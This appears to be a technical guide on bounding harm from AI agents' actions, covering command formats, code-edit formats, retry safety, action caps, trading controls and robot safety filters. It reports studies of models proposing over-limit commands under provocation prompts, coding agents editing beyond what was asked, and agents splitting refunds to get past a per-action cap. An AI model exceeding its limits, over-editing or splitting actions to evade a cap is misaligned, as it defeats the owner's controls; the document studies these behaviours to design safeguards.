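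The choice also changes what a cap limits. If the harness caps each step-wise increment at 10 millimetres, it limits the arm's speed, but the arm can still travel 300 millimetres in a 30-step chunk. If it caps each chunk-wise increment at 300 millimetres, the arm can travel just as far, but two consecutive commands could lie on opposite sides of the starting point, 600 millimetres apart. A designer who uses chunk-wise increments therefore also needs to limit the distance between consecutive commands.

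### A robot hand with mixed results

Relative commands did worse than absolute ones in one of two tests in *EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about how recordings of human hands can help robots discover useful movements. The researchers trained simulated hands by trial and error, with five training runs for each version. The relative versions performed about as well as the absolute ones when a hand and arm moved tools into target positions, but fell well behind when a hand repeatedly turned a large cube to new orientations.

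The study does not explain the difference. Its result is hard to compare with the robot-arm results because its models learned by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, and because its relative commands took the step-wise form. Gupta and colleagues added each increment to the previous target, not to the finger's measured position. If the cube blocks a finger, the target can keep moving while the finger stays where it is, and a typical position controller pushes harder as the gap between them grows. This may not be why the cube task went badly, but it is a reason to limit that gap as well as the size of each increment.

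Relative commands are therefore a sensible first choice for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations, but they are not better for every robot or training method. Neither study measured whether relative commands reduce damage.

### Rewriting a file or replacing a passage

Coding agents face the same choice whenever they edit a file. Rewriting the whole file is the absolute form. It puts every line at risk, including those the agent had no reason to change, and overwriting was the most common damage in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Some models also abbreviate long files with a placeholder such as "rest of the code unchanged", and if the harness saves that text as written, it deletes the code that the placeholder stands for.

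The relative form replaces one passage, which the agent identifies by quoting the existing text or by giving line numbers. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that several independently built agents had settled on replacing an exact piece of text.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, compared the formats by training the same small model separately on each. They then tested it on five sets of Python tasks:

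| What the model writes | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| The whole program | 57.1% |
| A replacement for a whole function | 57.3% |
| A replacement passage, located by at least three lines of surrounding text | 54.4% |
| A replacement passage, located by as little text as possible | 45.7% |
| Replacement lines, located by line number | 14.1% to 37.7% |

Replacing a whole function was as accurate as rewriting everything. On longer programs it used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model produces), 547 against 648, and solved 40.8% of tasks against 39.8%. The smaller scope therefore did not reduce accuracy, provided that the model replaced a complete unit of code. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for full coding agents. When agents could name the function they wanted to change instead of quoting its text, most models solved between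 1.2 and 5 percentage points more tasks. The weakest, GPT-5-nano, gained 20.8 points, mainly because it had often failed to produce any change before.

The best format also depends on the model. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) asked models to express 1,000 real code changes in different formats. GPT-4.1 reproduced 95% of the changes exactly with search-and-replace edits, and 81% with the standard patch format that programmers use. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano reproduced only 7% with search-and-replace edits, and 50% with standard patches. These models are old now, but a designer who switches to a cheaper model still has reason to retest the edit format.

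How a format fails matters more for bounding harm than these success rates. When a model misquotes the existing text, the harness finds no match and changes nothing. In the baseline runs of *SWE-Edit*, which used exact matching, 93.4% of GPT-5's edits had no formatting error, and the rates for three other models were between 75.6% and 82.0%. When an edit did have a formatting error, the agent mostly just had to try again. But when a model gives the wrong line number, the harness can put the change in the wrong place without detecting the error. When Cheng and colleagues turned off the usual consistency check for line-numbered edits, nearly all of the edits went through, but an automatic code checker found significant damage in the results.

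An edit format can use line numbers and still include a check on them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a format in which every edit must restate at least one existing line, even if it only inserts new code. In preliminary experiments, this reduced off-by-one errors in the line numbers.

Quoted text protects the file only if it matches in one place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested the search-and-replace format on 97 edits built from known correct answers, and 11 failed because the search text occurred more than once in the document. A harness that took the first match would sometimes change the wrong passage. When there are multiple matches, the harness should refuse the edit and request a longer quotation.

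Some harnesses instead loosen the match to avoid refusals. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn. One of them looks only for the first and last lines of the passage and, if there are several candidates, accepts a similarity of 0.3 for the text in between. This saves the agent some retries, but the tool may overwrite text the agent did not quote. However, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven systems, Mistral Vibe dropped approximate matching between April and July 2026 and now requires an exact, unique match.

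### Changes that nobody asked for

An edit can land in the right place and still change too much. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short functions and asked models to fix them. One bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version passed all the tests. A harness that allowed at most 20 changed lines would have rejected the edit, whether the model had sent a whole function or a replacement passage.

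In this study, asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible also reduced the average unnecessary change from roughly 20% of the function to 13%, and raised the share of bugs they fixed by 2.3 percentage points. But the instruction doesn't bound the size of unnecessary changes, since a model can ignore it.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined much larger changes, including 6,728 successful patches to real Python projects. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were not needed to pass the tests. The figure for human developers' patches was slightly higher, at about 14%, but the agents did worse than the humans on a stricter check. Of the agents' unnecessary blocks, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by making it raise an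 error on similar inputs.

The two studies show that passing the tests is weak evidence that an agent changed only what it should have. Neither compares edit formats, so they can't show which format produces fewer unwanted changes.

A more direct check compares the program's results before and after the edit. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, did this for statistical scripts made up of separate blocks, comparing the result of every block that the reviewer did not ask to change with its original result. The check caught deliberately planted damage in all 942 of those blocks and raised no false alarms on correct repairs. It works well there because each block produces a result that a program can compare, which many of an agent's other actions do not.

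### When a command runs twice

The main hazard of relative commands is that a retry can apply the same change twice. Suppose the shop receives ten mugs and the agent sends "add 10" to the stock system. The system adds them, but the network fails before the reply arrives. The harness can't distinguish a failed command from a lost reply, so it sends the command again, and the stock goes up by 20.

"Set the stock to 50" would have had the same effect however many times it ran. Engineers call such a command idempotent. "Add 10" is not idempotent, and neither is "take 10% off", which brings a $900 laptop to $810 the first time and $729 the second. Capping the size of each command does not help, because every repetition is within the cap. A refund is also a relative command, since it subtracts from the shop's balance. If the agent refunds $18 for a broken mug and the harness retries twice, the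 shop may pay $54.

One remedy is for the harness to give each request a unique key before the first attempt and send the same key with every retry. The receiving system records the keys of the commands it has carried out, and if a key arrives again, it returns the earlier result without repeating the command. Another is to state the expected old value, as in "change the stock from 40 to 50", so that the system acts only if the stock is still 40.

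Starting from 40 mugs, the retry then plays out as follows:

| Event | "Add 10" | "Add 10" with a unique key | "Change 40 to 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first command arrives | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The reply gets lost | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The harness tries again | 60 | 50, because the key is on record | 50, because the stock is no longer 40 |

The two remedies behave differently when other people are changing the same number. If a customer buys a mug just before the first command arrives, the stock is 39. The command with a key correctly produces 49, while "change 40 to 50" fails, and the agent has to read the stock again. If customers buy ten mugs between the first attempt and the retry, the stock is back at 40. When the agent retries the command with a key, the system recognises the key and leaves the stock alone. When it retries "change 40 to 50", the system accepts the command a second time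 and records ten mugs that don't exist. The system can prevent this by checking a version number that goes up with every change instead of checking the value.

Keys fail if the agent generates a new one for each attempt, which could easily happen after a crash that wipes its memory, so the harness should create and store them. The receiving system also has to record the key and make the change as a single operation. Otherwise, it could pay a refund, crash before recording the key, and pay again on the retry. Basing the key on the order number avoids some of these problems, but then a customer with two valid claims on one order receives only the first refund.

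A designer can sometimes turn a relative command into an absolute one. Instead of "refund $18", the tool could accept "set the total refunded on this order to $18". Repeating that command has no further effect, and if the customer has a second valid claim for $10, the agent sets the total to $28.

Absolute commands are not always safe to repeat either. If the agent sets a price to $20, a manager then changes it to $25, and a delayed retry of the agent's command arrives last, the price goes back to $20. Two agents can also overwrite each other's work. If both read a stock of 40 mugs, each sells one, and each sets the stock to 39, the recorded stock is one too high. Two commands to "subtract 1" would have correctly set it to 38.

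Replacing quoted text in a file already works like stating the old value. After a successful edit, the old text is usually gone, so a retry finds nothing to replace. However, an insertion that keeps the old text can be repeated. One example in the instructions for *SWE-Edit* replaces the line "import os" with two lines, "import os" and "import sys". A retry would find "import os" again and add a second "import sys". The duplicate import is harmless, but a duplicated line that charges a customer's card would charge the customer twice.

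Some harnesses add a check on the whole file. The editing tool described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects an edit if the agent has not read the whole file in the current session, or if something else has changed the file since. This protects other people's work from an agent with an outdated copy. It would not stop the repeated insertion, because the tool updates its record of the file after each of the agent's own edits and accepts the next one.

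### A rule for choosing

Whether the agent uses absolute or relative commands, the harness should calculate the resulting state before acting and limit how far that state can be from the current one. The designer can then choose between the two forms based on what the agent can know.

An absolute command is better if the agent knows what the final state should be, as with an advertised price. It is safe to repeat as long as nobody else has changed the value, and if the agent is wrong about the current state, the system tends to refuse the command. A relative command with a unique key is better if the agent knows only the change, or if several people and programs update the same number, as with stock levels and most payments. For files, the agent should replace a passage or a whole function, and the harness should accept the edit only if the text to be replaced appears verbatim exactly once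 in the file. For a robot arm that learns from demonstrations, chunk-wise increments have the best evidence so far.

Some older systems accept neither a key nor an expected old value. With those, the harness should never repeat a relative command automatically. It should first read the current state to check whether the command has already taken effect, and ask a person if that is unclear.

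## Capping the size of a single action

When an action exceeds a fixed cap, the harness can clip it, scale it down or refuse it. Clipping replaces each number outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. Scaling multiplies all the numbers in the action by the same factor, so that the largest one just fits within the cap. Refusing leaves the outside world unchanged, and a well-designed harness also gives the agent a reason for the refusal.

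A refund has only one amount, so clipping and scaling have the same effect. With a $200 cap, both reduce a $350 request to $200. They differ when an action contains several related numbers, as a robot's movements do.

### How clipping bends a movement

Suppose a robot's controller commands the gripper to move 2.0 units forward and 0.5 units left, and the cap is 1 unit in each direction.

| Treatment | Forward | Left | Angle from straight ahead | Distance |
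|---|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | 2.0 | 0.5 | 14° | 2.06 |
| Clipped | 1.0 | 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| Scaled by 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 14° | 1.03 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 | no movement | 0 |

Clipping shortens only the forward part, so the angle nearly doubles. For every 100 millimetres forward, the gripper drifts 50 millimetres to the left instead of 25, which is enough to miss a cup or hit something beside it. The distortion gets worse as the request grows. A request for 100 units forward and 1 to the left is almost straight ahead, but clipping turns it into a 45-degree diagonal. Scaling keeps the gripper on the intended line but stops it short.

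Both shortened movements are still slightly longer than 1 unit, because the cap applies to each direction separately. In three dimensions, a diagonal movement can be 1.73 times as long as the cap. A designer who wants to limit the distance has to cap the length of the whole movement.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, a study of training robots by trial and error, used scaling on a real arm with six joints. On each control tick, which is one cycle of the arm's controller, their limiter finds the joint with the largest requested change and calculates a factor α from it:

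α = min(1, 0.05 / largest requested change in radians)

change sent to each joint = α × change requested for that joint

If the model outputs a movement of 0.20 radians for the shoulder and 0.08 for the elbow, α is 0.25, and the joints move 0.05 and 0.02 radians. If no joint's movement would exceed 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), α is 1 and the movements are unchanged. The limiter does not apply to the gripper, presumably because a partly closed gripper could drop the object.

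Because this method preserves the direction of motion, one excessively large value slows the whole arm. If the model mistakenly outputs 5 radians for the wrist, α falls to 0.01 and the other five joints almost stop.

The arm's trials also offer weak evidence that the safety limits reduce harm. In simulation, some of the models had learned to shove a pot towards a can when the task was to lift the can and put it beside the pot. On the real arm, the same shove moved the pot much less, which Deng and colleagues attribute partly to the safety limits and partly to the way real objects behave on contact. They did not run the arm without the limits, so how much the limits helped is unknown.

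### What a cap costs a robot

A cap that doesn't hurt performance under one set of conditions can do so when those conditions change. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) present a method for making trained robots work faster or slower without retraining them. They tested it on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks whose controller clips each component of a movement to between −1 and 1. A value of 1 stands for 5 centimetres of travel or 0.5 radians of rotation.

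At normal speed, this cap affected almost no actions. At double speed, 59.7% of actions exceeded it in at least one component, so clipping would have distorted most of the robot's actions. The researchers avoided this by raising the cap to 4, so they did not measure how many tasks the clipping would have spoiled. The largest component they recorded at double speed was 1.52, so a cap of 1.6 would also have left every recorded action unchanged, while limiting errors to a much smaller size than a cap of 4.

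On their real robot, the cap was 35 millimetres and 0.06 radians per step. At 30 steps a second, that allows about one metre per second. No command exceeded the cap at any speed they tested, so in those tests it bounded the robot's errors without restricting its work.

Scaling preserves direction, but it can also make a robot fail more often. When Hu and colleagues slowed a real robot by splitting every movement into smaller steps, its average success on four tasks fell from 93.8% at normal speed to 82.5% when they asked for half speed and 55.0% when they asked for a fifth. They think this happened because a slowed arm produces sequences of observations unlike those in its training. Success stayed at 90% or above when they slowed the arm less during sharp changes of direction, which tend to come when it grasps or places something. A cap tight enough to shrink most of a robot's movements would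 probably cause similar trouble, though the study did not test caps.

### When the agent can't see the change

Clipping and scaling suit robots because a robot measures its own position. If the harness shortens a movement, the next reading shows where the arm is, and the model can plan from there. If the model plans a second of movement at a time, it works from the wrong position for about a second.

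A software agent usually knows only what the tool's reply tells it about the result of an action. Suppose a customer returns a faulty $350 coat, and the harness clips the refund to $200 but replies only "refund issued". The agent tells the customer that $350 is on its way and closes the claim. Unless the agent happens to look up the payment, it won't discover the mistake, and the shop will learn of it when the customer complains.

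Clipping is also worse than refusing when the request was a mistake. If the agent requests $1,800 for the $18 mug, a refusal costs the shop nothing and reveals that something is wrong. Clipping pays out $200, which is $182 too much, and hides the error. Clipping turns every oversized error into the largest error the cap allows. That is tolerable in a robot, where the next correction comes a fraction of a second later, but the shop may never get its money back.

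The harness could instead clip the refund and tell the agent, "refunded $200 of the $350 requested". The agent then knows that the full refund was not made, but the shop still pays $200 if the request was a mistake. Open clipping suits actions whose smaller version is useful and harmless, such as a search that returns the first 100 of 5,000 results and notes that there are more. It is unsuitable for bulk deletion, because deleting only the first 100 of 5,000 records may leave the shop's database in a partly changed state that nobody intended.

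A harness can also clip an action by accident if it refuses only part of it. Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each share order was far too high, and it also removed only 58 orders from the erroneous basket, letting the other 291 continue. If the parts of an action belong together, the harness should refuse the whole action when any part exceeds its cap.

Refusal also has a weakness, because somebody has to respond to it. A robot arm that receives 30 commands a second can't wait for a language model to reconsider each one, and stopping halfway through a movement may itself be dangerous. Whether to refuse an oversized action therefore depends on how soon the agent sees what really happened and whether it is safe to do nothing in the meantime.

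### A robot that refuses commands

Refusing commands can work on robots if the commands come slowly enough. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The models took one to three seconds to choose each action, while the robots' own controllers handled faster reactions.

Each command first went to a validator, a program that either let it through or blocked it and returned a reason, so that the model could try again. The validator blocked direct commands to move faster than 1.0 metre per second or turn faster than 1.5 radians per second. It also allowed only operations on a permitted list. On the wheeled robot, the model could send speeds, set navigation goals and read sensors, but it could not change the robot's settings or use other command channels, either of which might have let it bypass the speed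 limit. A log recorded every attempt, including the blocked ones.

The researchers tested four models from early 2026 on the wheeled robot. Each model attempted 20 ordinary tasks, such as moving forward one metre or patrolling between three points, and received 10 prompts designed to provoke unsafe commands, such as "Maximum speed, no limits". They repeated each task and prompt ten times.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Provocations that led to a blocked command | Median excess speed requested |
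|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.5% | 14% | 1.28 times the limit |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 9% | 1.22 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 31% | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.8% | 43% | 1.57 times |

Provocations led Llama 4 to propose a forbidden action 4.8 times as often as GPT-5.2, and led Gemini to propose one 3.4 times as often. The validator blocked all of these commands, so the top speed it allowed was the same for every model. Because the cap doesn't depend on the model's behavior, the shop can switch to a cheaper model without changing the worst that a single action can do.

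Perfect blocking is unsurprising, since the validator only had to compare a number with a limit. It did not check for collisions in general, so a robot moving at a permitted 0.9 metres per second could still hit someone. The provocations also don't measure how often these models exceed a limit by accident in ordinary work.

The refusals caused some tasks to fail, though how many is uncertain because the study included no runs without the limits. In 19% of failures, the model kept sending the blocked command without changing it. Such loops accounted for 4% of Claude's failures and 31% of Llama 4's. If those shares hold for the ordinary tasks on the wheeled robot, Llama 4 failed about one task in ten because of loops, and Claude about one in 200. Cardenas and colleagues had not yet built anything to break these loops. A harness that refuses actions should count consecutive refusals and, after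 three or so, stop the agent or pass the task to a person.

Telling the model the limits in advance may also help. When GPT-5.2 was given the limits, the share of provocations that led to a blocked command fell from 12% to 9%. In ROSA, an earlier system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it fell from 22% to 14%. With 100 prompts in each condition, differences of this size could be due to chance, but stating the limits takes almost no effort, and the models completed slightly more tasks when given them.

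### Limits on trading orders

Trading firms apply the same idea to orders. Their pre-trade controls check each order before it leaves the firm, and refuse it if it breaks a limit. The basic ones cover different errors:

- A maximum order size limits the number of shares, and a maximum order value limits the money. An order for a million shares at 10 cents is worth only $100,000, while 1,000 shares at $7,000 are worth $7 million, so each limit catches errors that the other misses.
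- A price collar refuses an order whose price is too far from the market price. If a share trades at $50 and the collar is 5%, a trader who drops a digit can't offer it at $5, however small the order.
- A credit limit refuses an order that would take a trader's or client's total commitments above a set amount. It is a cap on a total, but the firm checks it order by order.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Market Access Rule requires firms that send orders to an exchange to control the risks to themselves, other traders and the market. Firms set their own thresholds and must be able to justify them. The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is more specific. It requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages and on how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically.

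The European standard calls for firms to block or cancel an order that exceeds these limits rather than clip it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, adds that a block does not count as a hard limit if a trader can override it. Traders should not be able to change the limit alone. The firm's trading, risk and compliance staff should set it together, because traders know what the business needs, risk staff know what the firm can afford, and compliance staff know what the law allows.

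Recent inspections found that most firms have such controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Most had adjusted the limits to the type of algorithm and asset, but some had not documented who was responsible for the controls. ESMA reports a less favourable result from an EU-wide exercise in 2024, which followed the crash that Citigroup's order set off in Nordic markets. Most firms had controls, but practices differed widely and were "not always robust". The findings are compatible, since the British review covered only ten firms, all specialists in algorithmic trading.

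The American findings are more useful to someone designing a harness, because they describe how limits fail in practice. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees American brokers, lists these faults among others:

- Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, or could not show why they had chosen them.
- Some exempted certain types of order from the price check.
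- Some raised a limit during the day without approval, or without making sure that it went back down.
- Some let an exchange choose their limits for them.

Each of these can happen in the shop. The owner might cap refunds but forget the tool that issues store credit, raise the cap for the Christmas rush and leave it there until summer, or accept whatever default came with the software.

None of these publications counts the errors the controls stopped or the good orders they refused. They are evidence of what experienced supervisors consider sound and of common faults, but they don't measure how much harm the controls prevent.

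### Choosing the number

To choose a cap, the designer needs two things: the loss budget, which sets the highest cap the owner can afford, and a record of legitimate actions, which shows what each possible cap would cost. That cost is:

capability cost = *n* × *s* × *k*

Here *n* is the number of legitimate actions in a period, *s* is the share of them above the cap, and *k* is the cost of handling each of those another way.

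Suppose the shop's records show 400 legitimate refunds a month, and passing one to an employee costs $6 in working time. The agent still has the earlier loss budget of $3,000 a day for refunds and the limit of 15 refunds a day.

| Cap | Share of legitimate refunds above it | Passed to an employee each month | Monthly cost | Most the agent can lose in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 40% | 160 | $960 | $750 |
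| $100 | 15% | 60 | $360 | $1,500 |
| $200 | 4% | 16 | $96 | $3,000 |
| $500 | 0.5% | 2 | $12 | $7,500 |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0 | $0 | $15,000 |

The highest cap in the table that fits the budget is $200, and it costs the shop $96 a month. Raising it to $500 would save only $84 a month, but one bad day could then cost more than the owner's $5,000 budget. Most of the work is small refunds, so the first few reductions in the cap cost very little and greatly reduce the worst-case loss. Further reductions are a worse trade. Going from $200 to $100 would cost another $264 a month and reduce the worst day's loss by $1,500, so it pays only if the owner expects a day that bad at least once every six months or so.

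The result depends heavily on *k*. If one in five customers who have to wait for an employee never returns, and each lost customer costs the shop $50, then *k* rises from $6 to $16 and the $200 cap costs $256 a month. The cap costs even more if nobody is available at weekends. A shop can often reduce this cost without changing the cap by answering referred claims faster.

The record of past actions can be a misleading guide to where the cap belongs. It may contain old errors, so a cap just above the largest refund ever issued may be just above the worst mistake. It can also become outdated. If the shop starts selling furniture, the share of refunds above $200 could jump, much as the share of movements above the simulator's cap did when the robot doubled its speed. The harness should log each refusal, because a sudden rise in refusals means either that the agent is malfunctioning or that the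 cap no longer fits the work.

Even a well-chosen cap misses errors on small amounts. With a $200 cap, an extra zero gets through on any refund of up to $20, so the $18 refund for the mug could go out as $180. The shop can catch these errors with a second cap equal to the amount the customer paid, provided that the harness looks up that amount itself. This second cap barely limits what the agent can usefully do, since the shop rarely has reason to refund more than the price.

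Trading firms do something similar when they compare an order with a share's usual daily volume. An order for 50,000 shares may be routine for a large company's stock but exceed a day's trading in a small company's. FINRA recommends adjusting limits to the product in this way and having a substitute ready in case the comparison figure is missing. Citigroup's check on the whole basket failed because it had no such substitute.

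### Splitting an action into small parts

A cap per action doesn't stop an agent from dividing a large action into several smaller ones. After the harness refuses a $350 refund, the agent can still issue one for $200 and another for $150. It can issue an erroneous $1,800 refund in nine calls of $200 each. In general, refunding an amount *A* under a cap *c* takes *A*/*c* calls, rounded up.

An agent trying to satisfy a customer may split a large refund into several smaller ones without any bad intent, and a message such as "the maximum is $200 per refund" practically suggests doing so. When the harness rejects a refund, its message should therefore state the proper route, for example that an employee has to approve refunds above $200. But an agent can ignore a message, so better wording alone won't prevent splitting.

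Traders face the same temptation, and ESMA says they must not be able to get past a hard limit by splitting an order it has blocked. But firms also routinely sell large holdings in small pieces to avoid moving the price, which creates a problem for price collars. Suppose a collar allows each piece to sell for up to 2% less than the last sale. If every piece sells at that limit, a $50 share is selling for about $33 after 20 pieces, even though every order was within the collar. FINRA suggests comparing all the pieces with the price at the time of the first one. With $50 as the fixed reference, the collar would block any sale below $49.

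A robot's small movements add up too. Even with its limiter, the arm in *Prism-GRPO* can turn a joint by 1.25 radians, or 72 degrees, in a single plan of 25 movements.

The remedy is to cap the total effect on whatever could be harmed, rather than the size of each call. For refunds, the harness can add up what it has already paid on an order and refuse any call that would take the total above $200 or above the price paid. The absolute form of the refund tool, "set the total refunded on this order to $28", makes this simple, because each call specifies the total, so splitting a refund into several calls can't be used to exceed the cap.

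This still leaves errors spread over many orders, such as refunds issued under a misread returns policy. To contain those, the harness also has to limit the number of refunds the agent issues or the total it pays out.

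## Caps that change with the situation: safety filters on robots

The wheeled robot in the ROSClaw trials could drive at up to 1 metre per second, however close the nearest person was. That limit is needlessly slow in an empty warehouse and too fast right beside a person. Any fixed cap low enough for the most dangerous moment also slows the robot the rest of the time. Robots can measure distances, so a designer can make the cap depend on how close the danger is.

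### Slowing down near people

Industrial robots already do this through speed and separation monitoring. The method is part of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, whose 2025 edition took it over from a specification of 2016. Sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot must stop if that distance falls below a minimum. In simplified form:

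minimum distance = how far the person walks before the robot is still + how far the robot moves before it starts braking + how far it moves while braking + a margin

The margin allows for sensor errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer has to assume that the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

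Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the person walks 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 while braking. With a margin of 0.20 metres, the minimum distance is 1.09 metres. A slower arm also stops sooner, so the minimum shrinks quickly:

| Arm's speed | Person walks | Arm moves | Margin | Minimum distance |
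|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m | 0.51 m |

When a person is 0.6 metres away, this arm can keep working at 0.25 metres per second but not at 0.5. It can run at full speed when nobody is within 1.09 metres.

The person's walking accounts for more of the distance than the arm's movement does, so the calculation's accuracy depends mostly on the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the arm stopped, which is more than the minimum distance for an arm at full speed.

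### Control barrier functions

Speed and separation monitoring sets the robot's maximum speed. A control barrier function, the usual basis for a robot's safety filter, also accounts for direction, so it can slow movement towards an obstacle without slowing movement away from it.

The designer starts with a function that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Engineers call this function *h*, which here means a safety margin, not the harm of one action. If a gripper works near a wine glass, *h* could be the gap between them minus 20 millimetres.

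The filter then requires that *h* never fall faster than a set rate. In the step-by-step form used by Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, the condition is:

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

The designer chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, each step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin. Suppose the margin is 200 millimetres and the model keeps requesting 30 millimetres straight towards the glass:

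| Step | Margin left | Most the filter allows | Movement carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 mm | 40 mm | 30 mm |
| 2 | 170 mm | 34 mm | 30 mm |
| 3 | 140 mm | 28 mm | 28 mm |
| 4 | 112 mm | 22.4 mm | 22.4 mm |
| 5 | 89.6 mm | 17.9 mm | 17.9 mm |
| 10 | 29.4 mm | 5.9 mm | 5.9 mm |

The filter leaves the first two steps unchanged and then slows the gripper more and more. Each step leaves at least 80% of the remaining margin, so the margin never reaches zero, however many wrong movements the model outputs. With a fixed cap of 10 millimetres per step, the gripper would have moved more slowly from the start and still used up the whole margin after 20 steps.

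A smaller γ makes the filter interfere at larger margins. At 0.2, it starts to interfere with 30-millimetre movements when the margin drops below 150 millimetres. At 0.05, it would start at 600 millimetres, which could span most of a table.

For movements in several directions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It finds the action that satisfies the condition and is nearest to the requested one:

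minimise |*action* − *requested action*|², subject to the condition on *h*

If the model requests a movement of 30 millimetres towards the glass and 10 to the left when the margin is 112 millimetres, the filter sends 22.4 millimetres towards the glass and 10 to the left. This changes the movement's direction, which can carry the gripper past the glass. Clipping also changes a movement's direction, which is a defect when it happens without regard to the surroundings.

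An obstacle's movement also reduces the margin. If the margin is 100 millimetres, the filter lets it shrink by at most 20 in the next step. If somebody moves the glass 25 millimetres towards the gripper during that step, the gripper has to back away by at least 5. With several obstacles, the filter applies one condition for each, and sometimes no action satisfies them all. Park and colleagues' filter then stops the robot.

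The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the filter has accurate positions for every obstacle, and the arm follows its commands closely. It can still fail if an obstacle approaches faster than the robot can retreat.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to deal with unsafe actions in agents that learn by trial and error. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement substitutes some other safe action, such as braking or one picked at random. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

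Say an agent can move up to 40 millimetres forwards or backwards, but obstacles make anything beyond 20 millimetres unsafe in either direction. The methods then produce these movements:

| Method | Agent requests 30 mm | Agent requests 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by stopping | 0 mm | 10 mm |
| Replacement by a random safe action | anything from −20 to 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Projection | 20 mm | 10 mm |
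| Masking, by rescaling the agent's range | 15 mm | 5 mm |

Masking is simpler when the agent picks from a short list, because the harness can remove the unsafe options. For continuous movements, Krasowski and colleagues rescaled the agent's whole range to fit inside the safe range. This also changes requests that were already safe. An agent has to learn with this rescaling in place, or its movements will come out too short.

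They tested the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, with five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the agents safe. Replacement performed best on average, despite being comparatively simple to build. Penalising the agent whenever the safety check intervened improved results further.

That ranking partly reflects how the methods affect learning. Projection turns every unsafe action into one at the edge of the safe range, so a learning agent tries those edge actions too often. Random replacement makes it try actions from the whole safe range. A model that no longer learns doesn't benefit from this variety, and a random movement would often ruin its task. Projection keeps more of the model's original movement, which probably explains why recent filters for robot arms use it.

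### Filters for robots that follow instructions

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" into movements. These models often hit things in cluttered scenes. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a benchmark called SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks, either near the target object or in the robot's path. A model called π0.5 avoided collisions in only 17.1% of 1,600 trials that allowed every kind of movement.

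Their filter works in these steps:

1. A model that reads images and text names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements place it in space.
3. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the object, and uses another around the gripper.
4. A control barrier function based on the distance between the ellipsoids corrects each movement. This takes about a third of a millisecond.

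The filter raised the share of trials without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. When the researchers let the model move the gripper but not rotate it, the filter raised the share of trials without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% and the share of completed tasks from 50.9% to 68.1%.

A restriction can help a robot finish its work. Collisions did not end a trial in this benchmark, but they often spoiled it, because an obstacle that the arm knocked over could hide the target, or the arm could get stuck against things. A cap on refunds doesn't help the shop's agent in this way, because a wrong refund to one customer doesn't make it harder to serve the next.

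However, on the longest tasks, with rotation allowed, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The remaining collisions came mainly from perception errors, such as picking the wrong object as the obstacle or underestimating its size. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

#### When the obstacle moves

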